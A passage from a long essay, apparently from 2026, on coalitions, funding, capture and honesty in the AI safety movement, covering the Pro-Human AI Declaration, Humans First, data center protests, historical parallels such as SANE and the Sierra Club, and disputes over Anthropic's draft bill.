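All three groups in this example can be honest, since each can say that it wants more and that publication is a first step. Honesty gets harder as the coalition grows, because any two members may disagree in a way that embarrasses both. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n groups, so 3 groups have 3 possible quarrels and 20 groups have 190. If the union says publicly that Lantern's fears are science fiction, opponents will quote it for months, so Lantern asks the union to keep quiet, and the union asks the same of Lantern.

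### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, used the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people with opposite motives. Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because the closures remove their competition for a day. The Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers quietly supply money.

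Such an alliance can help pass a policy but also distort it. Rules that followed the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act made new coal power plants install equipment to remove sulfur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining interests wanted to stop utilities from switching to lower-sulfur western coal. Critics argued that a simple limit on emissions would have cost less.

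Under the newspaper test, an alliance of people with different motives is honest until someone hides money or coordination that supporters would want to know about. For example, a preacher who campaigns for Sunday closing laws is telling the truth, even if bootleggers like the laws too. The congregation would hardly be shocked to learn of the bootleggers' support, but it would be shocked to learn that one of them had paid for the preacher's leaflets.

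The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023, describing people who fear AI as the Baptists and company heads who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. Whether this is fair depends largely on whether the proposed rule exempts small developers.

### The Pro-Human declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety nonprofit, brought about 90 political, religious and labor leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. They didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to a Verge article excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). On March 4 FLI released the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's announcement, lists 33 principles. The signatories include Steve Bannon, once President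 Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; and the American Federation of Teachers.

People sometimes describe this coalition as even broader than it is. FLI's Ben Cumming said that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* printed the remark and said all four had endorsed the declaration, but Sanders' name was not on the list of signatories in May. Cumming's remark was defensible, because Progressive Democrats of America, an ally of Sanders, signed the declaration, and Sanders has since introduced a stricter bill of his own. The claim that Sanders himself signed appears to be a mistake, and a coalition proud of its breadth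 has little reason to correct mistakes of that kind.

The declaration is stronger than the three groups' compromise in the example above. It calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. FLI could include this because the drafters combined many groups' demands instead of keeping only those that all the groups already shared. Religious groups got a ban on legal personhood for AI, parents' groups got protections for children, and unions got a demand for shared prosperity. Agreeing to a list of principles is also much easier than agreeing to a bill, which would have to specify who pays for what.

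The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The preamble mentions risks to national security, civil liberties, family life and faith, and the Inquirer notes that the new allies do not necessarily share AI safety advocates' worst fears. The omission is fairly mild, because the prohibition is stated openly and FLI's views are well known. But the reasons behind a demand matter when someone offers a compromise. If a company showed that it could control a superintelligent system that would also put half the country out of work, people who fear extinction might accept the system, but the unions would not. The requirement for public support only postpones that disagreement.

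One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a note saying that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration. The note appears under its name on the website. Such a note lets a group join without pretending to agree with every line. Bannon and Rice probably don't mean the same thing by "liberty," but few of the other signatories added a note.

### The origins of Humans First

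Humans First, another signatory, was an attempt to bring the same mixture of people into one organization. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account. Joe Allen, a writer who covered technology for Bannon's War Room program, met the two leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and policy nonprofit, in 2025. Allen doubted that AI would bring collective ruin but shared some of their concerns, and by that summer they were discussing a new group. In January 2026 Oliver Zhang, CAIS's managing director, and a colleague incorporated Humans First in California. CAIS also incubated the group and gave it a loan, according to NBC reporting that Transformer quotes.

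Humans First launched publicly in March as a nonpartisan movement, with Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, leading its left wing and Amy Kremer leading its right. Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and helped get the permit for the Trump rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. She took no part in the attack.

That month more than fifty people came to a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. A Spitfire News reporter who attended wrote that the three organizers who spoke had all worked on the left and that the audience seemed to lean that way too. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The organizers stressed that the group was nonpartisan, and McCoy spoke of "weird bedfellows," but they mentioned only briefly that the group supported a bill from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. The bill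 would stop children from using companion chatbots without a parent's permission. The reporter thought it would probably force adults to prove their age with identity documents, and nearly everyone in the room had just raised a hand to say mass surveillance worried them.

Nobody at the meeting could fairly say that Humans First had hidden its conservatives, who were all over its social media accounts. They could more fairly complain that it hadn't told them enough about the bill. Someone who joined that night because of surveillance might well have read what the Florida law could require and thought the organizers should have told them. Organizers in this position can describe the bill, say which parts their own members dispute, and accept that some people will leave.

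Exactly a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the experiment ended when Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer in charge. She said the original plan was "a great idea" in theory but "just wasn't going to work," because left and right use different words and work in different ways. Transformer's reporter thought attacks from Trump's allies in the technology industry had also played a significant role. Allen left because he wanted to stay outside both parties. McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organization before leaving too.

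Separating the two wings probably made honesty easier. Kremer could tell conservatives that she supported Trump, and progressives could say they opposed him, without either offending a partner in the same organization. But a group based in one party is easier for that party to absorb. The separation also stays honest only if both wings acknowledge their common origin.

### The astroturfing charge

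Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier and advises Innovation Council Action, made the common origin the main subject of an attack. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he called Humans First a fake grassroots movement and a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. He focused on Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

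Kremer denied the charge. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given money to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. CAIS did not respond to Transformer's questions, though its policy lead, speaking personally, had said earlier that the two organizations shared a mission.

The charge combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies.

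| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS staff founded Humans First | Transformer and The Dossier name the same two people; an organizer confirmed the incubation to Spitfire News | Documented |
| CAIS lent it money | Kremer told Transformer in the summer that the group had not repaid the loan, and declined to say how large it was | Documented, except for the amount |
| Moskovitz's foundation funded CAIS | Over $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 | Documented |
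| Moskovitz paid for Humans First | His foundation's grants to CAIS, and a remark in the Washington Examiner about early funding that could refer to either group | Possible indirectly; no direct payment shown |
| The protesters in its photographs were fake | A political consultant's claim about one post | Apparently false |
| Its purpose is censorship | Schachtel's reading of its safety proposals | Allegation only |

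Kremer's denial is compatible with the documented facts. A group can be legally separate from CAIS and still owe it money, and Moskovitz's foundation can have supported CAIS without ever paying Humans First. But her answer would not have told a conservative donor the most important fact, that a nonprofit with a very different set of supporters had started the group and lent it money.

On this evidence, the charge of concealed sponsorship is partly right. Humans First called itself grassroots when CAIS had just launched it, and Schachtel reported that its website did not name the founders. But when a reporter asked, an organizer immediately told her about CAIS, which people running a secret operation would not do. A sentence about CAIS on the website and a published figure for the loan would have answered most of the charge. Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, disclosed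 that connection in its article about the group.

On May 18 Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to require testing and government approval of dangerous AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists an FLI staff member as a signatory, along with Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs an AI safety group and had recommended Kremer for her job. Conservatives and AI safety professionals therefore overlap, which makes it harder to call either group a front for the other.

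### The alliance against data centers

Humans First soon found a more popular subject. It coordinated protests against data centers on July 18, with at least 125 planned across the country. The organizers wanted more openness from developers, protection for water and health, and well-paid union jobs (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026, *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*). Kremer and some others said they did not support moratoriums on new data centers. In September the group also ran a bus tour, the "AI Data Center Revolt," through states with close elections (Talcott, 2026, *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*).

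Many of the protesters wanted something else. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people who wanted to stop data center construction altogether. Hardly any of them knew much about Humans First. Their local organizer, Renee Spaziani, learned that day from a journalist about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. Some progressives worried about the group's politics had written to her beforehand, but she preferred to talk about the data center. The Kenilworth protesters could work with Kremer partly because most of them did not know who she was or that she opposed a moratorium.

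In November, voters in ten states sided against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Williams (2026) reports in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* that the measures included bans and moratoriums. Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, already had 125 local moratoriums, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). In the small city of Wilmington, officials asked voters to rezone four pieces of land for data centers, and about 80 percent voted no on each, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

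We can learn almost nothing from these votes about how many people fear extinction. Suppose 80 percent of voters who fear extinction oppose a local data center, and 80 percent of voters who have never thought about extinction oppose it too, because of noise and electricity bills. Then 80 percent will vote against it, however many people fear extinction. Volcovici and Baertlein list the main complaints as power bills, water and pollution. One protest organizer in Texas did mention unregulated AI, but in Seismic Foundation research reported by the Inquirer, the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

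Gage also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so someone angry about a substation would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. Researchers could learn more by comparing these results with votes on warehouses or power lines of a similar size. If voters opposed data centers much more strongly, that would at least suggest that AI itself was part of the reason.

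The bans might still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, which some people who fear extinction would welcome. But a developer that loses a vote in Ohio can build in another county or another country. The votes also show politicians that they can oppose the AI industry and win, which could help safety groups get meetings. A group can accurately say all this, but it would mislead a senator if it described the 40 results as a mandate to ban superintelligence.

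The alliance also tests whether safety groups will correct their partners. One protester in Imperial County, California, called it "dystopian" that a proposed data center could take 260 million gallons of water a year from the Colorado River. That is about 800 acre-feet, or roughly one four-thousandth of the 3.1 million acre-feet that the local irrigation district has a right to each year. A safety group that knows this can support the protesters' demand for a say in the decision without repeating a water argument that its own researchers wouldn't defend.

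### What exclusion cost SANE

Some coalitions eventually have to decide whom to exclude. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) was founded in 1957 to oppose nuclear weapons tests. In May 1960, days before a large SANE rally at Madison Square Garden, Senator Thomas Dodd's internal security subcommittee summoned the rally's organizer, Henry Abrams, and asked him about communist ties. Abrams refused to answer. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair, then asked him privately and dismissed him when he refused again.

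The rally drew nearly 20,000 people. Dodd then told the Senate that communists had infiltrated SANE and called on its leaders to remove them. SANE's board objected to having a Senate committee supervise its membership, but largely did what Dodd wanted. It announced that people who followed communist or other totalitarian doctrine were not welcome, and required local chapters to accept new charters on those terms.

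The leaders had a serious reason for the rule, because SANE criticized American and Soviet tests alike, and a member who would never criticize Moscow made that position look insincere. But roughly half the chapters in the New York area, where SANE was strongest, refused the new terms and left. The chemist Linus Pauling, one of its most famous supporters, resigned as a sponsor, and many students went to other peace groups. The rule also discouraged candor, because members with communist sympathies could now stay only by hiding them.

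SANE kept its access to Washington. Cousins later carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and in 1963 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. Dodd himself had co-sponsored a Senate resolution calling for such a ban. But the exclusions may not have been necessary. Dagmar Wilson, who founded Women Strike for Peace with several SANE members in 1961, said she would not bar communists from the group when a House committee questioned her in December 1962. Newspapers mocked the committee, and the group kept lobbying for the treaty.

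These two cases can't show which policy works better, especially as fear of communism was fading by 1962. But they do suggest that SANE's board could have chosen a better rule, requiring every spokesperson to condemn Soviet tests as readily as American ones. That rule would have protected the group's message, and anyone could have checked whether spokespeople followed it without asking about their private beliefs.

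### Violence and the radical flank

AI safety groups urgently need to decide what to do about violence. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says he had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people over a shooting at the same house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

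PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers." We can't conclude from one suspect's reading habits that warnings about extinction cause violence, and Transformer's writer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not produced a wave of attacks on oil executives. But a group that says AI may kill everyone should expect some listeners to ask whether force is justified. It can honestly answer that attacking people is wrong and that burning down one office would not stop other developers.

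CAIS had already faced this problem with its own staff. It parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that people should respond to AI development by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant shutting the labs down. His own organization signed the Pro-Human declaration, as did several CAIS employees, so he remained in the wider coalition after losing the job. Unlike SANE, CAIS acted on something a person had said in public, so its decision gave nobody a new reason to hide their beliefs.

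Moderates may benefit from having radicals in the same movement, a possibility sociologists call the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, and whether it had a radical agenda.

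Radical tactics by the second group increased support for the moderate one. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect. In earlier experiments, published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. A moderate group may therefore gain support while the cause as a whole loses it.

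The finding gives moderates an uncomfortable incentive, because a group could publicly condemn an attack while privately welcoming the contrast. If it encouraged the radicals or coordinated with them, its condemnation would be a lie. The experiments made the contrast easy to see, since participants read about two distinct groups with different tactics. But the man accused of attacking Altman's home belonged to no militant organization that the public could compare with PauseAI, and he had posted on PauseAI's server. Many people who heard the news may have seen the moderates and the radical as part of the same group.

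## How do donors, parties and companies capture a movement?

SANE rewrote its membership rules in 1960 after a senator publicly told it to. Most groups that drift from their purpose do so without being ordered to. Their staff adjust a little each time a grant comes up for renewal, a friendly party wins an election, or one kind of email raises three times as much money as another.

### Donors

The American Pain Foundation called itself a voice for people with chronic pain. In December 2011, ProPublica reported that drug and medical device companies had provided 90 percent of the foundation's $5 million income in 2010. The foundation's guides for patients and journalists played down the risk of addiction to opioid painkillers, which contributed to over 16,000 American deaths that year. On May 8, 2012, the Senate Finance Committee opened an inquiry into ties between opioid makers and groups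 like this one. The same day, the foundation announced that it was closing because of "irreparable economic circumstances."

The timing doesn't prove that the inquiry closed the foundation, since companies may already have been cutting their gifts. But without those gifts it would have had about $500,000 a year, a tenth of its budget. Companies don't need to give instructions to a group that depends on them this much, because every employee knows what they could lose their job for writing in a patient guide. Much of what the foundation said was probably sincere. Doctors had left many people in pain, and the companies paid to amplify people who already believed this and had little reason to look for evidence against it.

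The Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, took more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010, mostly from Chesapeake Energy's head, Aubrey McClendon, and others connected with the company. The money paid for the club's campaign against coal-fired power plants, which compete with gas. The club kept the gifts secret while its executive director, Carl Pope, promoted gas as a cleaner alternative and some of its local chapters fought gas drilling. In 2010, Pope's successor, Michael Brune, persuaded the board to stop taking the money and give up about $30 million more that the club had expected. Members learned of the gifts only in February 2012, when Time was about to publish the story.

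The club had opposed coal before McClendon paid for the campaign, so his gifts did not buy that position, but they may have made the club less willing to oppose gas. The timing fits this explanation, because the club started a campaign against gas in 2012, after it had given up the money. By then, however, it also had a new director and more evidence about the harm from drilling.

A donor can also rule out a position before a group has considered it. The investor David Gelbaum, who gave the Sierra Club more than $100 million, told the Los Angeles Times in 2004 that he had warned Pope in 1994 or 1995 that the club would "never get a dollar from me" if it ever came out against immigration. The board adopted a neutral policy on immigration in 1996, and members upheld it in 1998 by about 60 percent to 40. The members' vote makes it hard to credit Gelbaum with the result. But few of them could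 have known about his condition, and people on both sides would have wanted to know that opposing immigration might cost the club his donations.

### Parties

The sociologists Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed 5,398 people at 27 American antiwar demonstrations between January 2007 and December 2009. Over that period Democrats took control of Congress and then the presidency, and the crowds shrank from tens of thousands to a few thousand or fewer. Democratic protesters left fastest, falling from 37 percent of the crowd in January 2009, when Barack Obama took office, to 19 percent that November.

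In a crowd of 100 with 37 Democrats, if the other 63 people all kept coming, a drop in the Democratic share to 19 percent would mean that only about 15 Democrats still came and about three in five had left. The wars continued. In December 2009 Obama announced that he would send another 30,000 troops to Afghanistan, and no large protest followed.

Heaney and Rojas concluded that many Democrats had been protesting against President Bush as much as against the wars. Fatigue and the recession must have kept some people at home, but they should have affected Democrats and everyone else about equally. Democrats may have stopped protesting because they sincerely trusted Obama to end the war in Iraq, and that explanation is harder to rule out. The party did not have to ask anyone to stop, because its supporters in the movement were also loyal to the party and sided with it when the two conflicted.

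AI safety groups will face a similar test in 2027. Guardrails Action has promised to mobilize against politicians who refuse to commit to safety regulation, and after the midterms many of the politicians with the power to let it down will be Democrats.

### Staff

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis existed to defeat polio and raised money through an annual appeal called the March of Dimes. In April 1955 scientists announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. The sociologist David Sills had been studying the foundation's volunteers, and in *The Volunteers* (1957) he expected the foundation to find a new purpose once polio was nearly defeated, because its volunteers had come to value the organization itself. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis. It is now called the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

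This is a poor example of employees protecting their jobs, though people sometimes tell it that way. Sills mostly studied volunteers, who had no salaries to protect, and the foundation announced its new goal publicly, so donors who cared only about polio could leave. Capture by staff is harder to see. A research director whose career depends on a warning may keep repeating it after the evidence has weakened. A policy analyst may soften their criticism of a company where they hope to work next.

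### Supporters

A group that relies on small donations has no single donor to please, but it soon learns which messages raise the most money. Suppose the Lantern Project sends half its mailing list an explanation of licensing, which raises $4,000, and the other half an attack on a chief executive, which raises $20,000. Both emails are true. If Lantern then sends mostly attacks for a year, its supporters will know a lot about executives but very little about licensing, and Lantern will have trouble accepting any compromise with the people it has taught them to despise.

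William Brady and colleagues at Yale found evidence of this kind of learning in 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. People who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. Users whose followers were politically moderate responded most strongly to the rewards. The study covered only individuals. An organization has editors who can resist these rewards, but it also measures the response to every message and has to meet payroll.

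### Telling capture from sincere agreement

Donors choose groups they already agree with, so a group's agreement with its funder is only weak evidence of capture. Suppose we think a group has a 30 percent chance of being captured, and that on a disputed question a captured group would side with its funder 95 percent of the time and an independent one 70 percent of the time. If the group sides with its funder, our estimate rises only to about 37 percent, whereas it falls to about 7 percent if the group opposes the funder.

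These figures are invented, but they show why disagreement is so informative. The disagreement has to be about something that matters to the funder, though. If captured groups feel free to dissent a quarter of the time, on matters the funder doesn't care about, seeing one disagreement lowers the chance that a group is captured only from 30 to 26 percent.

Four questions help to separate capture from agreement:

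- Did the group hold its position before the money, jobs or votes arrived?
- Do people with similar beliefs and nothing to gain say the same thing?
- Has the group opposed its backer on something that mattered to the backer?
- Has it said in advance what would change its mind?

The Sierra Club passes the timing test on coal but does badly on gas. The pain foundation depended so heavily on its backers that really opposing them would have put its survival at serious risk. A group can also pass the test for one backer and fail it for another. If an organization's small donors hate AI companies, attacking those companies shows that it is independent of them, but not that it is independent of its donors.

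### Anthropic's place in the movement

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a subject of AI safety campaigns and a source of their money and people. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led its first large funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. Anthropic also gives to groups, including Public First Action, that support candidates who favor regulation.

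These ties became much more valuable on November 19, 2026, when Anthropic went public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest public offering ever. Many employees in the campaigners' community will have shares to give away, and a group that hopes for those gifts already has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

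Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the cruder theory that companies invented the fear of AI to sell products or shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. He also points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. So the belief that AI is dangerous came before the companies, and people with nothing to gain from it hold it too. This evidence doesn't cover the separate belief that Anthropic should therefore build it first, which few people could have held before Anthropic existed and from which its employees have a great deal to gain.

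### The charge against Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS organized an attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public," and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company."

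Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, describes CAIS's more detailed charges against Anthropic. CAIS said that Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, to investors as a core advantage. It also said that Anthropic had weakened its responsible scaling policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause on its own, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

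The charge about the policy is correct in substance, and it matters to anyone who defended Anthropic because of that commitment. But the signatories wrote that the company had "quietly" weakened its pledges. That word is unfair for at least this change, because Anthropic published the new policy in February and one of its leaders explained it to Time.

The more than 1,000 signatories disagree about what "self-serving regulation" means. They include CAIS's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Safety campaigners mean that Anthropic wants rules that are too weak, while accelerationists usually complain that it wants rules strict enough to hurt smaller rivals. Hendrycks openly said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything," so the signatures are not evidence of support for a particular law.

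CAIS was less clear about its own role. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined a rare coalition." Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in its newsletter that CAIS had led the statement. The website gives CAIS email addresses, so its involvement was not secret, but the press release would have misled readers about who started the campaign. Some signatories also run AI companies of their own, and Hendrycks began advising Anthropic's competitor xAI on safety in 2023 for a token salary. These facts don't make the charges false, but they do mean that the test for capture applies to Anthropic's critics too.

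Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, goes further in *Anthropic delenda est*, arguing that Anthropic does a harm its rivals don't by popularizing the idea that superintelligence can be safe if the right company builds it. Nate Soares (2026), MIRI's president, responds to the company's own reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He writes that anyone who builds something so dangerous because they can't stop the race has an even greater duty to do everything in their power to change those circumstances. He also describes a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed the subject when asked whether AI could kill everyone. If that account is fair, Amodei wasn't candid about a basic question.

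### The dispute over the draft bill

The charge about lobbying rests partly on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in harm, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

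Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." Shakeel Hashim objected in Transformer that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

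Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough." Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and left out some things the company would eventually like to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but thinks this one was a bad starting point for negotiations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judges the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, given the state laws it would have replaced.

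### The defense

Anthropic's defenders point out that it has supported rules that bind it. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which most of the industry wanted. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development." In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry."

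This is evidence of sincerity, but some of these positions burden Anthropic more than others. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required little that it wasn't already doing. A law that applies to every developer may even help a careful company by raising its competitors' costs. An enforceable pause would burden Anthropic far more, but it has asked only for the option of one. Support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be the strongest evidence of sincerity.

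The blogger Scott Alexander offered a different defense in *Against SURA*, an essay from around the beginning of November 2026. He granted that building superintelligence is dangerous but argued that safety-minded companies should stay in the lead anyway. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness." Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*: safety-minded companies should stop even if others keep racing, their employees should quit, and safety-minded countries should restrict AI even if their rivals don't.

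Alexander's first choice is a global pause. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in what careful companies do if it fails. The following invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a global pause has a 20 percent chance of happening and gives humanity a 90 percent chance of survival. Without a pause, the chance is 60 percent if a careful company leads and 40 percent if a careless one does. With the careful company in front, the overall chance is:

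0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

If the careful company quits, and by doing so raises the chance of a pause to 30 percent, the result is worse:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

Quitting would be worth it only if it raised the chance of a pause above 52 percent. But if a careful leader offers a 45 percent chance of survival instead of 60, staying in the race gives 0.54, and quitting becomes slightly better. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is.

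Critics dispute that assumption. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 credits Anthropic with improving some competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be under a month when it most needs time for safety work. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving says Alexander argues against a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's stronger version, a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody follows, so it risks much less of its lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail, but thinks people who resign and explain why help even if it does.

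Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the principle in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He sees little practical difference between this plan and openly seeking to dominate, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad guys. Alexander replied that he prefers a pause by all governments and, failing that, one agreed among the safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

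People can support the argument without being captured, but it is very convenient for those with jobs or shares at Anthropic. They could make their sincerity easier to judge by naming a condition under which they would leave. They might say that Anthropic should stop if its lead falls below a month, or if it refuses a pause that two competitors have accepted. Anyone who defended the company for promising to pause, and now defends it for continuing to compete, should explain what changed.

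### Where funded groups have opposed Anthropic

Several organizations with money from Anthropic's early investors, or other ties to them, have publicly opposed the company.

| Organization | Link to an early investor | Opposition to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Over $10.5 million from Moskovitz's foundation, 2022 to 2024 | Led the MisAnthropic Statement |
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving is its main funder | Published criticism of the draft bill |
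| MIRI | Past grants from Moskovitz's foundation and gifts from Tallinn | Its president signed the statement |
| FLI | Tallinn co-founded it | Its chair, president and head of government affairs signed |

The disputes concern Anthropic's power to release models, the fate of state laws and the company's reputation just before a share sale. Because these matter to Anthropic, the disputes are good evidence that its early investors do not control the whole movement. They are stronger evidence of independence for some groups than for others. CAIS had reportedly received nothing from Moskovitz for several years, so it had less to lose. FLI doesn't need Tallinn's money, because Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Transformer is the clearest case, since it criticized the draft while Coefficient Giving was still providing most of its funding. But Moskovitz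 has said he moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, so the criticism did not threaten his personal fortune.

Groups that take Anthropic's own money would be a harder test. None of the roughly 90 signatories named on *The MisAnthropic Statement*'s website lists a position at Public First Action, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode or the Secure AI Project. Their absence proves little, because Calvin had attacked the draft bill a month earlier, and lobbyists who may need Anthropic's support for a bill have an ordinary reason to avoid insulting it.

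### Depending on a few funders

Funding can change a movement even if every group in it is honest. Suppose a movement has ten small groups, five that favor audits and five that favor a pause. A foundation that sincerely prefers audits gives the first five enough money to employ ten people each, while the others can afford only one each, so the movement now has 50 advocates for audits and five for a pause. Nobody has changed their mind or hidden anything, and each group would pass the test for capture. But a senator who hears from all 55 would conclude that 91 percent of experts prefer audits.

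Something like this may have happened in AI safety. PauseAI reported raising about $600,000 in roughly three years, while Moskovitz's foundation alone gave CAIS more than 17 times as much in under two years. CAIS also does expensive technical research, so the gap doesn't measure how much the foundation dislikes pauses. But when a few donors pay most of the salaries, the number of professionals who hold a view is a bad guide to how many informed people hold it.

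Relying on a few donors also makes groups fragile. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund, one of the field's largest funders, disappeared within days, and groups that had counted on its grants had few other donors to turn to.

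## Can election spending be open about who pays and why?

Six months before FTX collapsed, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main donor to a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for Congress in Oregon who wanted to prevent pandemics. Voters could look up where the money came from, rivals attacked Flynn for it, and he lost the Democratic primary badly. People worried about disasters from new technology returned to elections in 2026 with far more money, but voters often could not find out before election day who was paying, and many advertisements did not mention the issue their sponsors cared about.

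### Public First Action's donors

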